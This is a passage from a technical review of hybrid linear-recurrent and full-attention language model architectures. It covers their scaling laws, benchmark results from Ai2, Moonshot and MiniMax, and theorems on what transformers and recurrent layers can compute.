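L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With α and β fixed at 0.22, B came out at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. That looks like a small difference. But D is raised to such a low power that a transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data to make up for it.

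The exponents did not differ measurably between the designs, so there is no clear evidence that the hybrid's lead over the transformer widens with computation, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM seemed to. Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in tokens will rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but this projection comes from a looser fit in which the exponents could vary. At 10²² FLOP, their predicted loss for the hybrid is about 0.04 lower than for the transformer, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The formula did predict the finished 7-billion-parameter hybrid's loss to within 0.3%, which gives the extrapolation some support.

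### Which words the hybrid predicts better

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) breaks down the difference in loss by type of word. The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower than Olmo 3's on nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning, and about 0.02 lower on words like "the" and "of". Its lead comes from many small improvements. When the correct word was one that carries meaning, the hybrid gave it about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 did, so if Olmo 3 gave a word 50%, the hybrid gave it about 52%.

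The hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 nearly vanished on repeated text and closing brackets, but not on opening brackets. Every layer of Olmo 3 can look up anything within 4,096 tokens, while only a quarter of the hybrid's layers can, so the near tie suggests that a quarter is enough to handle nearby repeats.

Ai2 also compared a hybrid, a transformer and a purely recurrent model, each with a billion parameters. The hybrid did best on words that carry meaning and weren't repeats, followed by the recurrent model and then the transformer. The recurrent model did worst on repeated words. This agrees with Allen-Zhu's finding that recurrent models lose details over a few hundred tokens, and it explains how a hybrid can have the lowest average loss without being better at retrieval.

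### After post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it on examples of reasoning and good answers. Merrill and colleagues post-trained Olmo Hybrid in much the same way as Olmo 3, and the results were mixed.

| Test | Olmo 3, reasoning | Hybrid, reasoning | Olmo 3, final | Hybrid, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
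| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The "reasoning" columns show models that Ai2 trained on long worked-out solutions, and the "final" columns show models that it then trained to answer directly. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so the gaps of 2 or 3 points in the reasoning columns amount to about one problem. The gaps of 10 to 13 points in the final columns are harder to dismiss. The hybrid scored better on knowledge and chat but worse on multi-step problems.

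Merrill and colleagues suspect the training examples, which Ai2 had chosen with Olmo 3 in mind. Software is another possible cause. The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they switched off an optimisation called compilation, probably because small rounding errors built up as the recurrent layers updated their memory again and again. Switching it off made the hybrid slow. At 32,000 tokens it wrote 1,066 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 1,422 with compilation on and 1,247 for Olmo 3. (Another passage in the same paper puts the slow figure at only 654.)

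A better fix was to store the recurrent memory in 32-bit numbers and leave compilation on. That memory takes up only about a mebibyte per layer, so doubling it uses very little extra space. The problem was small, but someone had to find it, and engineers have already spent years finding the equivalent problems in full attention.

### Moonshot's comparison with full attention in every layer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, provide the comparison that Ai2's work lacks. Their baseline has full attention in every layer, in the compressed multi-head latent form. Their hybrid replaces three quarters of the layers with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which can forget different parts of its memory at different rates. It has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot also tested a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, trained all the models with the same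 recipe, and used 1.4 trillion tokens for the comparison. *Kimi Linear* gives these scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on RULER:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid with KDA | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The hybrid with KDA won both tests, while the one with Gated DeltaNet roughly tied with full attention. Olmo Hybrid uses a version of Gated DeltaNet, so the tie is some evidence that its lead on long texts came largely from the sliding windows in its baseline. Moonshot invented KDA and chose which results to put in its headline chart, so it would help if another laboratory repeated the tests. But even if the KDA hybrid only tied with full attention, it would have a practical advantage, because it needs up to 75% less memory for its key-value cache and generates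 text up to six times as fast after a million tokens.

Kimi K3 uses the same design at a much larger scale. It is more efficient than Kimi K2, but the gain came from several changes at once, so it can't be credited to KDA. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models Moonshot tested, which is good evidence that a hybrid can work near the frontier. Nobody has trained a full-attention version of K3, so no one knows whether it would have been better or worse.

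### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax adopted linear attention before most of its rivals. *MiniMax-01*, from January 2025, describes models that use mostly Lightning Attention, with a full-attention layer at regular intervals. MiniMax trained them on inputs of up to a million tokens and ran them on up to 4 million. Its reasoning model M1 kept Lightning Attention, but M2, released in October 2025, has full attention in all 62 layers. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active per token.

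Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the change in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* During the development of MiniMax-01, hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But by then they no longer trusted the test to predict how an even larger model would do on real work, and they didn't know what other weaknesses they might have missed.

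The rest of Sun's argument is about software. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, which many conversations exceed. In practice, many linear layers spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, even in training. They are also more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.

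Two standard techniques for serving models are also awkward with a recurrent memory. Prefix caching reuses stored work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. With a key-value cache, the server can keep the entries up to the point where the two texts differ. A recurrent layer blends all the earlier text into one memory, so the server has to have saved a copy of that memory at the right point. In speculative decoding, a component that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the model rejects the third token, the server has to restore the recurrent memory to its state after the second. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable, and Moonshot and Alibaba have since put large hybrids into service.

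The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the claim about multi-hop reasoning but gives no scores for linear attention, so it is hard to judge how large the deficit was. The claim is credible because MiniMax had good reason to want its earlier design to succeed. But it concerns one kind of linear attention, Lightning Attention, which reduces the weight of older text at a fixed rate and has no delta rule to correct what it has stored.

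### MiniMax's tests of sliding windows

The report does give scores for a different experiment, in which MiniMax tried to convert M2 into a hybrid of full and sliding-window attention. MiniMax took a partly trained full-attention model, restricted some of its attention to a window, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The experiment didn't test linear attention, though its scores can be mistaken for evidence against it.

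| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several items, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating into English with a reference book | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The translation test gives the model a grammar and word list for a language with almost no speakers online, so it has to learn the language from the text provided. The windowed version did much worse on this test, although its MMLU and MATH scores showed no sign of a problem.

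After post-training, results on shorter tasks were mixed. The windowed version scored higher at following instructions, 27.2 to 23.1, and on one customer-service test, 67.5 to 62.3. It scored lower on a similar test set in a telecoms company, 21.0 to 32.5, and on fixing bugs in real software projects, 50.2 to 54.7. MiniMax wanted M2 for long tasks that take many steps and use tools, so these losses mattered more to it than the gains.

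Sun attributes the failure to converting an existing full-attention model. Some attention heads learn early in training to retrieve information from far back in the text, and later training hardly changes them. If the window cuts such a head off from distant text, the model loses an ability that it can't easily relearn elsewhere. A model that has windows from the start can learn to do this retrieval in its full-attention layers. Google reported only a slight loss from the narrower windows in Gemma 3, and Sun recommends Gemma to anyone who wants to pursue the idea.

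### Sparse attention

MiniMax's 2026 model, M3, replaced full attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends to a small selection of earlier tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a rival family of models, reports that M3 was the best at avoiding false answers among the open-weight models it compared. That comparison tests the whole model, so it can't show what sparse attention contributed.

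Moonshot has also moved away from full attention, starting from a hybrid model. Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces all 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. In each of these sparse layers, an indexer scores earlier positions and picks up to 2,048 of them for the current token to attend to. After a million tokens, that is about one position in 500.

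Suppose one token out of 100,000 is relevant and has a score of 12, while all the others score 0. Full attention gives the relevant token 62% of the weight and spreads the other 38% over the 99,999 irrelevant tokens. If the indexer picks the relevant token and 2,047 others, the relevant token gets 99% of the weight. If the indexer misses the relevant token, that token gets no weight, and the layer cannot detect the error.

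The indexer selects tokens again at each step, so a token it misses at one step can still be selected later. This is the main difference from a sliding window, which permanently drops tokens that move out of range, and from a recurrent layer, which may no longer store the token precisely. Because the indexer might select any token, the model has to keep the keys and values of all of them. Sparse attention therefore reduces computation but not storage, while recurrence reduces both. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash, another recent open model, combine sparse attention with recurrence.

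### Sliding windows against converted linear attention

Several groups have reported that converting a trained transformer to linear attention preserves almost all of its performance. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simpler change works just as well. It restricts attention to a sliding window in ordinary transformers with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, without further training.

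The one refinement is to keep the first four tokens of the text always visible. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so even when nothing relevant is available to a head, its weight must go somewhere. Transformers learn to put it on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Without them, a windowed model fails badly as soon as the window moves past the start of the text. Most earlier papers on conversion compared their models with a windowed model that lacked these tokens.

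With a window of just 64 tokens, including the four sinks, the models kept 93.2% of their original MMLU score and 99.0% of their average over six benchmarks. The best converted models, called QRWKV6, kept 92.4% and 99.1% after training on at least 350 million tokens. The windowed version had the best average for nine of the eleven original models. (One of the nine is doubtful, since its scores match the original's on every test, which looks like a copying mistake.)

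A 64-token attention window is far too short for some tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, it got 75.6% right with full attention and none with the 64-token window. A 512-token window raised that to 41.7%, compared with 29.6% for the best conversion of the same model. The conversion did better on a programming test, by 45.1% to 39.6%.

Retrieval was worse: in texts of about 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found a hidden identifier 99.8% of the time with full attention, 23.0% with a 512-token window, and 5.8% after conversion by the LoLCATs method. If the identifier's position is random, it falls inside the window about one time in eight, so the windowed model's success was partly luck. Windows usually beat low-compute conversions, as Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues argue, but both are poor substitutes for full attention on long texts.

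The study also left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, the kind that companies release. It is a good argument against converting every layer with a small training budget. It doesn't apply to Olmo Hybrid or Kimi Linear, whose developers trained them as hybrids from the start.

### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement goes away once the comparisons are matched by what they replaced and how.

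| Comparison | What replaced full attention | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet, in place of windows | From scratch | Hybrid learns from less data |
| Kimi Linear | KDA | From scratch | Hybrid ahead on short and long texts |
| MiniMax's early hybrids | Lightning Attention | Not stated in detail | Equal on benchmarks, worse at multi-hop reasoning |
| MiniMax's M2 experiments | Sliding windows | Conversion | Equal on short texts, worse on long ones |
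| Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues | Linear attention or windows in every layer | Conversion | Windows usually ahead, both far behind on long texts |

A hybrid's performance depends heavily on the kind of recurrent layer it uses. In Ai2's smaller experiments at 1 billion parameters, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 0.669 on a combined test of mathematics, code and question answering, where lower is better. The transformer scored 0.682, and a hybrid with Mamba-2 scored 0.698. With the same data, Ai2 could have concluded that hybrids beat transformers or that they don't, depending on which layer it chose. Lightning Attention is simpler than Mamba-2 in that its rate of forgetting doesn't depend on the text. MiniMax's disappointment with Lightning Attention is therefore compatible with Moonshot's success with KDA.

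The laboratories also had different goals. Sun treats efficient attention purely as a way to save computation, and argues that developers who want a model to learn more from each token would use other methods. Merrill and colleagues argue that recurrent layers do help a model learn more from the same text, and their training curves support this. But for a company that sells a coding agent, a model that learns faster is a poor choice if it makes more mistakes 40 steps into a long task.

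Short benchmarks can't settle whether hybrid models beat full-attention transformers at scale. A model that attends to only 64 tokens at a time keeps 99% of its average score on six of them, and a version of MiniMax's M2 with windowed attention matched the original on MMLU but scored 18 points lower on a RULER task at 128,000 tokens. Ties on short benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a replacement for attention works. Olmo Hybrid and Kimi Linear both have clear leads, which are more informative than ties, but they are mainly evidence about knowledge rather than long-range reasoning.

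The biggest concern about hybrids is multi-step reasoning. MiniMax noticed a weakness there, and Olmo Hybrid fell behind on competition mathematics after post-training. MiniMax's problem could easily come from Lightning Attention, and Olmo Hybrid's from training examples chosen for a transformer. K3's results on long coding tasks suggest that a well-made hybrid can avoid these problems.

For models trained from scratch with up to about 50 billion parameters, the evidence favours hybrids that use the delta rule and keep full attention in about a quarter of their layers. They learn at least as well as full-attention transformers and cost less to run on long texts. No one has published a matched pair of hybrid and full-attention models above that size. The most useful experiment would be to train one of each with a few hundred billion parameters, choose the post-training examples separately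 for each, and compare them on tasks longer than 100,000 tokens. This would be expensive, and developers who are replacing their last full-attention layers with sparse ones have less and less reason to pay for it.

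## What is proved about the limits of transformers, and whether it binds in practice

Each comparison of hybrids with full-attention transformers covers a few models and tests, whereas a theorem can apply to every model of a given design, including those nobody has trained. Theorists have proved such limits for transformers, which perform a fixed number of steps in one pass, and for recurrent networks, which have a fixed-size memory. Nearly all of these theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, and some depend on unproved assumptions, so a limit can be real and still never affect a model in use.

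### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1, so a single gate can check whether most of a million inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

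In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. Each attention layer computes weighted averages, and such circuits can do the necessary adding, multiplying and dividing, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 20 for a million tokens. Merrill and colleagues explain that the limit also holds for numbers of a fixed size, such as the 16-bit numbers in real models, and in 2025 David Chiang extended it to numbers with far more bits.

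The usual example of a task outside this limit is a shell game with five cups. If a ball starts under the cup in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, and then those in positions 1 and 2, leaves the ball in position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in position 2. A network therefore has to combine the swaps in order and can't just count how often each one occurred. This is called state tracking, and it is also needed to follow a program that exchanges the values of its variables.

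A circuit can combine the swaps in parallel. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and five cups have only 120 rearrangements. The circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at logarithmic depth.

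In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant-depth threshold circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. So if the classes differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. TC⁰ circuits can track four cups or fewer. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives another problem that is at least as hard as the five-cup one, deciding whether two points in a maze are connected.

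### Whether the assumption has been settled

Nobody had proved that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ as of January 2026, when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described the separation as widely believed but a fundamental open problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still assumes a version of it.

*Ceiling of a Task* also uses that assumption to show that random sequences of rearrangements are hard, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few contrived inputs. The usual argument is that any sequence can be disguised as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement after each step and undoing it just before the next. The final result stays the same, so a circuit that was nearly always right on random sequences could solve the difficult ones too.

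Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ appears to have still been an open question at the end of November 2026. AI systems settled so many old problems that autumn that a September paper could be out of date. The closest result is the November proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. In March, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) had improved on a ten-year-old record for threshold circuits only two layers deep. Its lower bound on the number of gates grows faster than the square of the input length. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would take a bound above every power of the length, at every fixed depth.

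Most theorists would bet that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but another popular assumption has just failed. Since 1999, many results had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, shallow circuits could track the cups, and the argument against transformers would no longer hold.

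One limit doesn't depend on any such assumption. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem by Lijie Chen and colleagues about chained lookups. The prompt contains several tables, and the answer from one determines where to look in the next, such as finding a person's city and then that city's mayor. The tables come in reverse order, so the model can't work through them as it reads. If the width of the layers grows much more slowly than the input, a transformer with L layers can't do L of these lookups on long enough inputs, but one with L + 1 layers can.

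### How extra steps move the limit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers with plenty of blank padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so adding blank tokens can't take them beyond that class. The padding lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but each calculation still passes through the same number of layers.

Chain of thought is different because the model reads its own results back. In the shell game, it can write down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand lines. To write each line, it only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, which takes a small, fixed number of layers.

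Transformers can compute much more if they write out enough intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Ye and colleagues summarise several proofs that a constant-size transformer with a chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. Such algorithms can solve every problem in NC¹ and probably many more. The chain may need to be as long as the algorithm's running time, and it has to fit in the model's context. It has also been proved, without any assumption about complexity classes, that a single-layer transformer with a chain of thought can do L chained lookups when an L-layer transformer without one can't.

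LeCun's complaint that no reasoning happens within a single token therefore has some mathematical support, but so does the reply that the model can reason across many tokens. The proofs concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. They also assume that every step is correct. If a model writes each line of the shell game correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 1,000 swaps without an error only 37% of the time.

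Extra layers also help. A transformer can merge swaps in pairs, as a circuit can, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. If each round takes two layers, a 32-layer transformer can do 16 rounds, enough for 65,536 swaps, and two more layers would double the number of swaps. The TC⁰ theorem therefore rules out a single transformer that works at every length, but not an ordinary deep transformer that tracks the cups at any length likely to come up in practice.

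A looped transformer gets extra depth without extra weights by sending its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. This suits the shell game, because every round of merging is the same operation. If each round takes two layers, a two-layer block would handle 1,000 swaps in ten loops and a million in 20. The number of loops has to grow with the input, because a network with a fixed number of loops has a fixed depth and the old limit still applies. Each loop takes as much computation as a new set of layers would, and the loops have to run one after another. Unlike a chain of thought, they also produce no text for a person to check.

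### What a fixed-size memory can't hold

Recurrent networks have a different limit, and its proof is simpler. Suppose a network has to read a text and then repeat it. Two different texts must leave its memory in two different states, or it would repeat both in the same way. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of V words can take Vⁿ forms, so the network can repeat every text only if

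n ≤ b / log₂ V

Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers can repeat long sequences that recurrent networks can't, because a transformer's key-value cache grows with the text. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about complexity classes, and better training can't remove this limit on recurrent networks.

The limit is high for a modern layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores 552,960 numbers, or about 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so the layer could in principle hold about 530,000 tokens, the length of several long novels. The translation LSTM of 2014 stored 8,000 numbers, which would hold about 7,700 tokens at the same precision.

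No real layer comes close to that, because it can't pack its memory as efficiently as a compressed file. Values with overlapping keys interfere with each other. Each of the layer's 30 matrices can keep at most 96 values fully separate, so the layer can keep 2,880 if it spreads them evenly across the matrices. That is still far more than enough for the five birth years that Allen-Zhu's recurrent models sometimes lost after 500 tokens. The copying bound therefore can't explain that failure, which supports Allen-Zhu's view that the models hadn't learned what to keep.

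Chain of thought helps a recurrent network less than it helps a transformer. According to Ye and colleagues, Wen and colleagues proved in 2025 that writing intermediate steps makes a recurrent network strictly more powerful, but still exponentially weaker than a transformer with chain of thought on some algorithmic problems. The proof relies on mild complexity assumptions. If the network no longer stores part of the input, writing more steps can't recover it. Wen and colleagues found that letting the network retrieve passages from the input, or adding some attention, helps close the gap.

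### Which recurrent layers can track state

An LSTM can track the cups in one pass with a fixed-size memory, because it can store the current arrangement and update it nonlinearly at each swap. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, apparently can't do this in one pass. But an LSTM is slow to train, so theorists have asked whether a linear recurrent layer can track the cups too.

Merrill and others proved in 2024 that early state-space models such as S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰, like transformers. At each token, these models multiply each entry of their memory by a separate factor and add new content. Multiplying an entry by 0.5 and then by 0.9 gives the same result as the reverse, while the result of two swaps can depend on their order. Merrill and others also showed that a linear layer can escape the limit if its update mixes the entries and depends on the token.

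The delta rule mixes memory entries. Before adding new content, Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ, where k is the key and β is between 0 and 1. If the memory holds the values (3, 7), the key is (1, −1)/√2 and β is 1, the result is (5, 5). Both values have been replaced by their average, so their original order is lost. Multiplying by I − 2βkkᵀ instead swaps the values, giving (7, 3).

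This change is known as allowing negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The swap turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so it has an eigenvalue of −1. With the original range of β, the eigenvalues can't go below 0, so the layer can shrink a difference between two values but can't reverse it. Merrill and colleagues adopted the doubling in Olmo Hybrid. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which are among the best-known hybrids, don't use it, so the proofs that hybrids can track state don't apply to them.

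The number of layers a network needs depends on what one token can do. If each token swaps two cups, a single Gated DeltaNet layer with the doubling is enough, because each swap is one reflection. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case in which one token can rearrange all the cups. It modifies Kimi Delta Attention so that the forgetting gates, one for each entry of the key, can also be negative. A negative gate reflects the memory in one direction, the delta rule reflects it in another, and the two reflections together make a rotation. A rotation by a third of a turn, for example, lets the layer count in threes.

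| Layer | What it can do to its memory at each token | Five cups, any rearrangement per token |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, Mamba-2 | Fade | Impossible at any fixed depth, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Mamba-3 | Fade and rotate | Impossible in one layer |
| Gated DeltaNet with doubling | Fade and reflect | Four layers are enough, one isn't |
| Complex KDA | Fade, reflect and rotate | Three layers are enough, one isn't |

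The single-layer results assume limited precision or, for Complex KDA, that the memory can reach only finitely many states and that no update makes it grow. It is unknown whether Gated DeltaNet without the doubling can solve some of the hardest problems in NC¹.

Even a layer that can represent swaps may not do them reliably. With the usual formula, β approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the layer multiplies by I − 1.98kkᵀ instead of I − 2kkᵀ, each swap shrinks the difference between the two values by 2%. After 100 swaps, only 13% of the difference is left, and (3, 7) has become about (4.7, 5.3). Siems and colleagues cite recent work finding that linear recurrent networks have trouble correcting small errors before they build up.

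### What hybrids can do that neither part can

Since attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers can track state, a hybrid should be able to do both. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can also do tasks that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do alone. Their example, state-based recall, is a short program with a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the bit at the position the first variable holds.

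Suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, with positions numbered from 0, and a is 3 and b is 1. The bit at position a is 0 before the program swaps a and b, and 1 afterward. With enough swaps, a transformer can't compute the final value of a, assuming TC⁰ differs from NC¹, and with a long enough list, a recurrent network can't store all the bits. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to find the final value of a and then use attention to look up the bit. It can also look up the five bits first and then swap them. One switch between layer types is enough, and nobody knows whether more switches add anything.

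Their broader theorem is that hybrids with enough blank padding tokens can solve every problem in NC¹. Barrington showed that any such problem can be rewritten as a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The padded attention layers do the rewriting, and the recurrent layers carry out the rearrangements. A padded hybrid can therefore work out whether a long logical formula made of ANDs and ORs is true. Both theorems require recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues and assume an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. It is an open question whether a hybrid could evaluate such formulas without the padding.

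Ye and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction, again using the chained lookups. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't do L lookups, even if each of those layers is followed by 2^(3L²) linear layers, while L + 1 layers of full attention are enough. With L = 2, one full-attention layer and 4,096 linear layers can't do two lookups, but three full-attention layers can. This is compatible with the other theorems because the state in the shell game is one of only 120 arrangements, while the tables in this task grow with the input and eventually exceed any fixed-size memory.

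The theorem only applies to very long inputs, and its own formula shows how long. It requires

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

where H is the number of heads, d the width of a head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the input. A layer with 32 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers has H · d · p = 65,536. With L = 2 the exponent is 1/1,024, so n would have to be at least 65,536 to the power of 1,024, a number with almost 5,000 digits. The result is real mathematics about how the designs differ in the limit, but it has no bearing on any text a model will read. Ye and colleagues themselves call the task theoretical and say its practical implications need testing.

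They also compare full attention with a form of sparse attention that selects whole blocks of tokens. The test problem is to decide, for each number, whether it and some earlier number add up to a multiple of M. One small full-attention head can do this, but a single sparse layer needs a total width that grows in proportion to block size, because the matching number could be in any block. Unlike the lookup theorem, this result could matter at ordinary lengths, though it covers only one layer and real models have dozens.

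### From "cannot express" to "will fail"

To test whether trained networks behave as the theorems suggest, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet network and a hybrid on short programs that required state tracking, recall or both. They also trained versions of the Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid that had no negative eigenvalues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the hardest setting, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both.

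| Model | State tracking | Recall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Falls quickly with length | Near-perfect | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet | Near-perfect | 67.6 | Falls with length |
| Hybrid | Near-perfect | 100 | Near-perfect |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3 | 67.2 | Weak |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The pattern fits the theory well. Negative eigenvalues greatly improve state tracking but barely affect recall. Without them, a hybrid tracks swaps only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that hybrids without them, such as Qwen3.5, may also track state poorly.

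But the theorems can't directly explain these failures. A list of 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers, so the recurrent network didn't reach the memory limit set by the copying bound. Merging 128 swaps takes only seven rounds, so a moderately deep transformer could do it too. More likely, each network could easily learn the tasks that suited its layers. Gated DeltaNet can represent a swap in one step that works at any length. A transformer has to learn a merging procedure with a separate stage for every doubling of the length, and training may never produce one.

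If so, the theorems are a useful guide to what will be hard for a network to learn, but they give little indication of the length at which it will fail. The experiment also favored the recurrent designs, because the training programs for state tracking included checks that revealed the values of variables along the way, and every model was trained specifically for these tasks. A large language model is trained mostly on ordinary text and code.

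Tests of Mamba-3, which can rotate its memory, give a similar result. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) compared it with Mamba-2 on three tasks, using a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Parity means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones.

| Model | Parity | Counting in threes | Arithmetic without brackets |
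|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

Rotation helps only when its angle depends on the token. To compute parity, the network can rotate its memory by half a circle at each 1 and leave it unchanged at each 0. With a fixed angle, the memory would rotate by the same amount for both.

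Parity is in TC⁰, since a threshold circuit can count the ones, so the TC⁰ theorem doesn't explain why Mamba-2 fails at it. It fails because Mamba-2 can only multiply its memory by positive factors, which can't flip a value back and forth as parity requires. Complexity classes are too coarse to capture this restriction, so a task being in TC⁰ doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn it.

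The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Liang and Song trained Mamba-3 models with and without rotation on 100 billion tokens of web text. The versions with rotation were better at predicting long books beyond the length they had trained on. On a set of long-text tasks, rotation raised the average score from 10.6 to 13.2 for a model with 444 million parameters, but the score fell from 9.8 to 9.5 for one with 187 million. Both sizes scored so low that the difference may not mean much for a useful model.

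### Does greater expressive power explain better scaling?

Merrill and colleagues' hybrid learned general knowledge from fewer tokens than Olmo 3, even though answering exam questions about history doesn't involve tracking swaps. To explain how expressive power could help beyond programs about swaps, they use a simplified model of training from Michaud and colleagues (2023), in which learning a language means learning a huge number of separate small tasks. Some of the tasks are common and most are rare, and a network learns each one after seeing enough examples of it. The loss falls smoothly because it averages over all the tasks.

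They add that a given design can express only some tasks. A design needs T examples to learn a compact rule for a task it can express, but a larger number, T′, to build something like a lookup table for a task it can't. A design that can express more tasks will therefore learn more from the same text than a less expressive one. If the lookup tables take up more parameters than the rules, it may also have parameters to spare for tasks that both designs can express.

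In their scaling law, the coefficient B determines how much data a model needs. If lookup tables eventually work as well as rules, their theory gives

B ∝ (1 − ε) · T^β + ε · T′^β

where ε is the share of tasks that the design can't express and β is 0.22. The transformer's measured B was 1.13 times the hybrid's. Suppose the hybrid can express every task, and that a lookup table takes 1,000 times as many examples as a rule. The transformer would then have to be unable to express about 4% of tasks to produce that ratio. If a lookup table took a million times as many examples, 0.7% would be enough.

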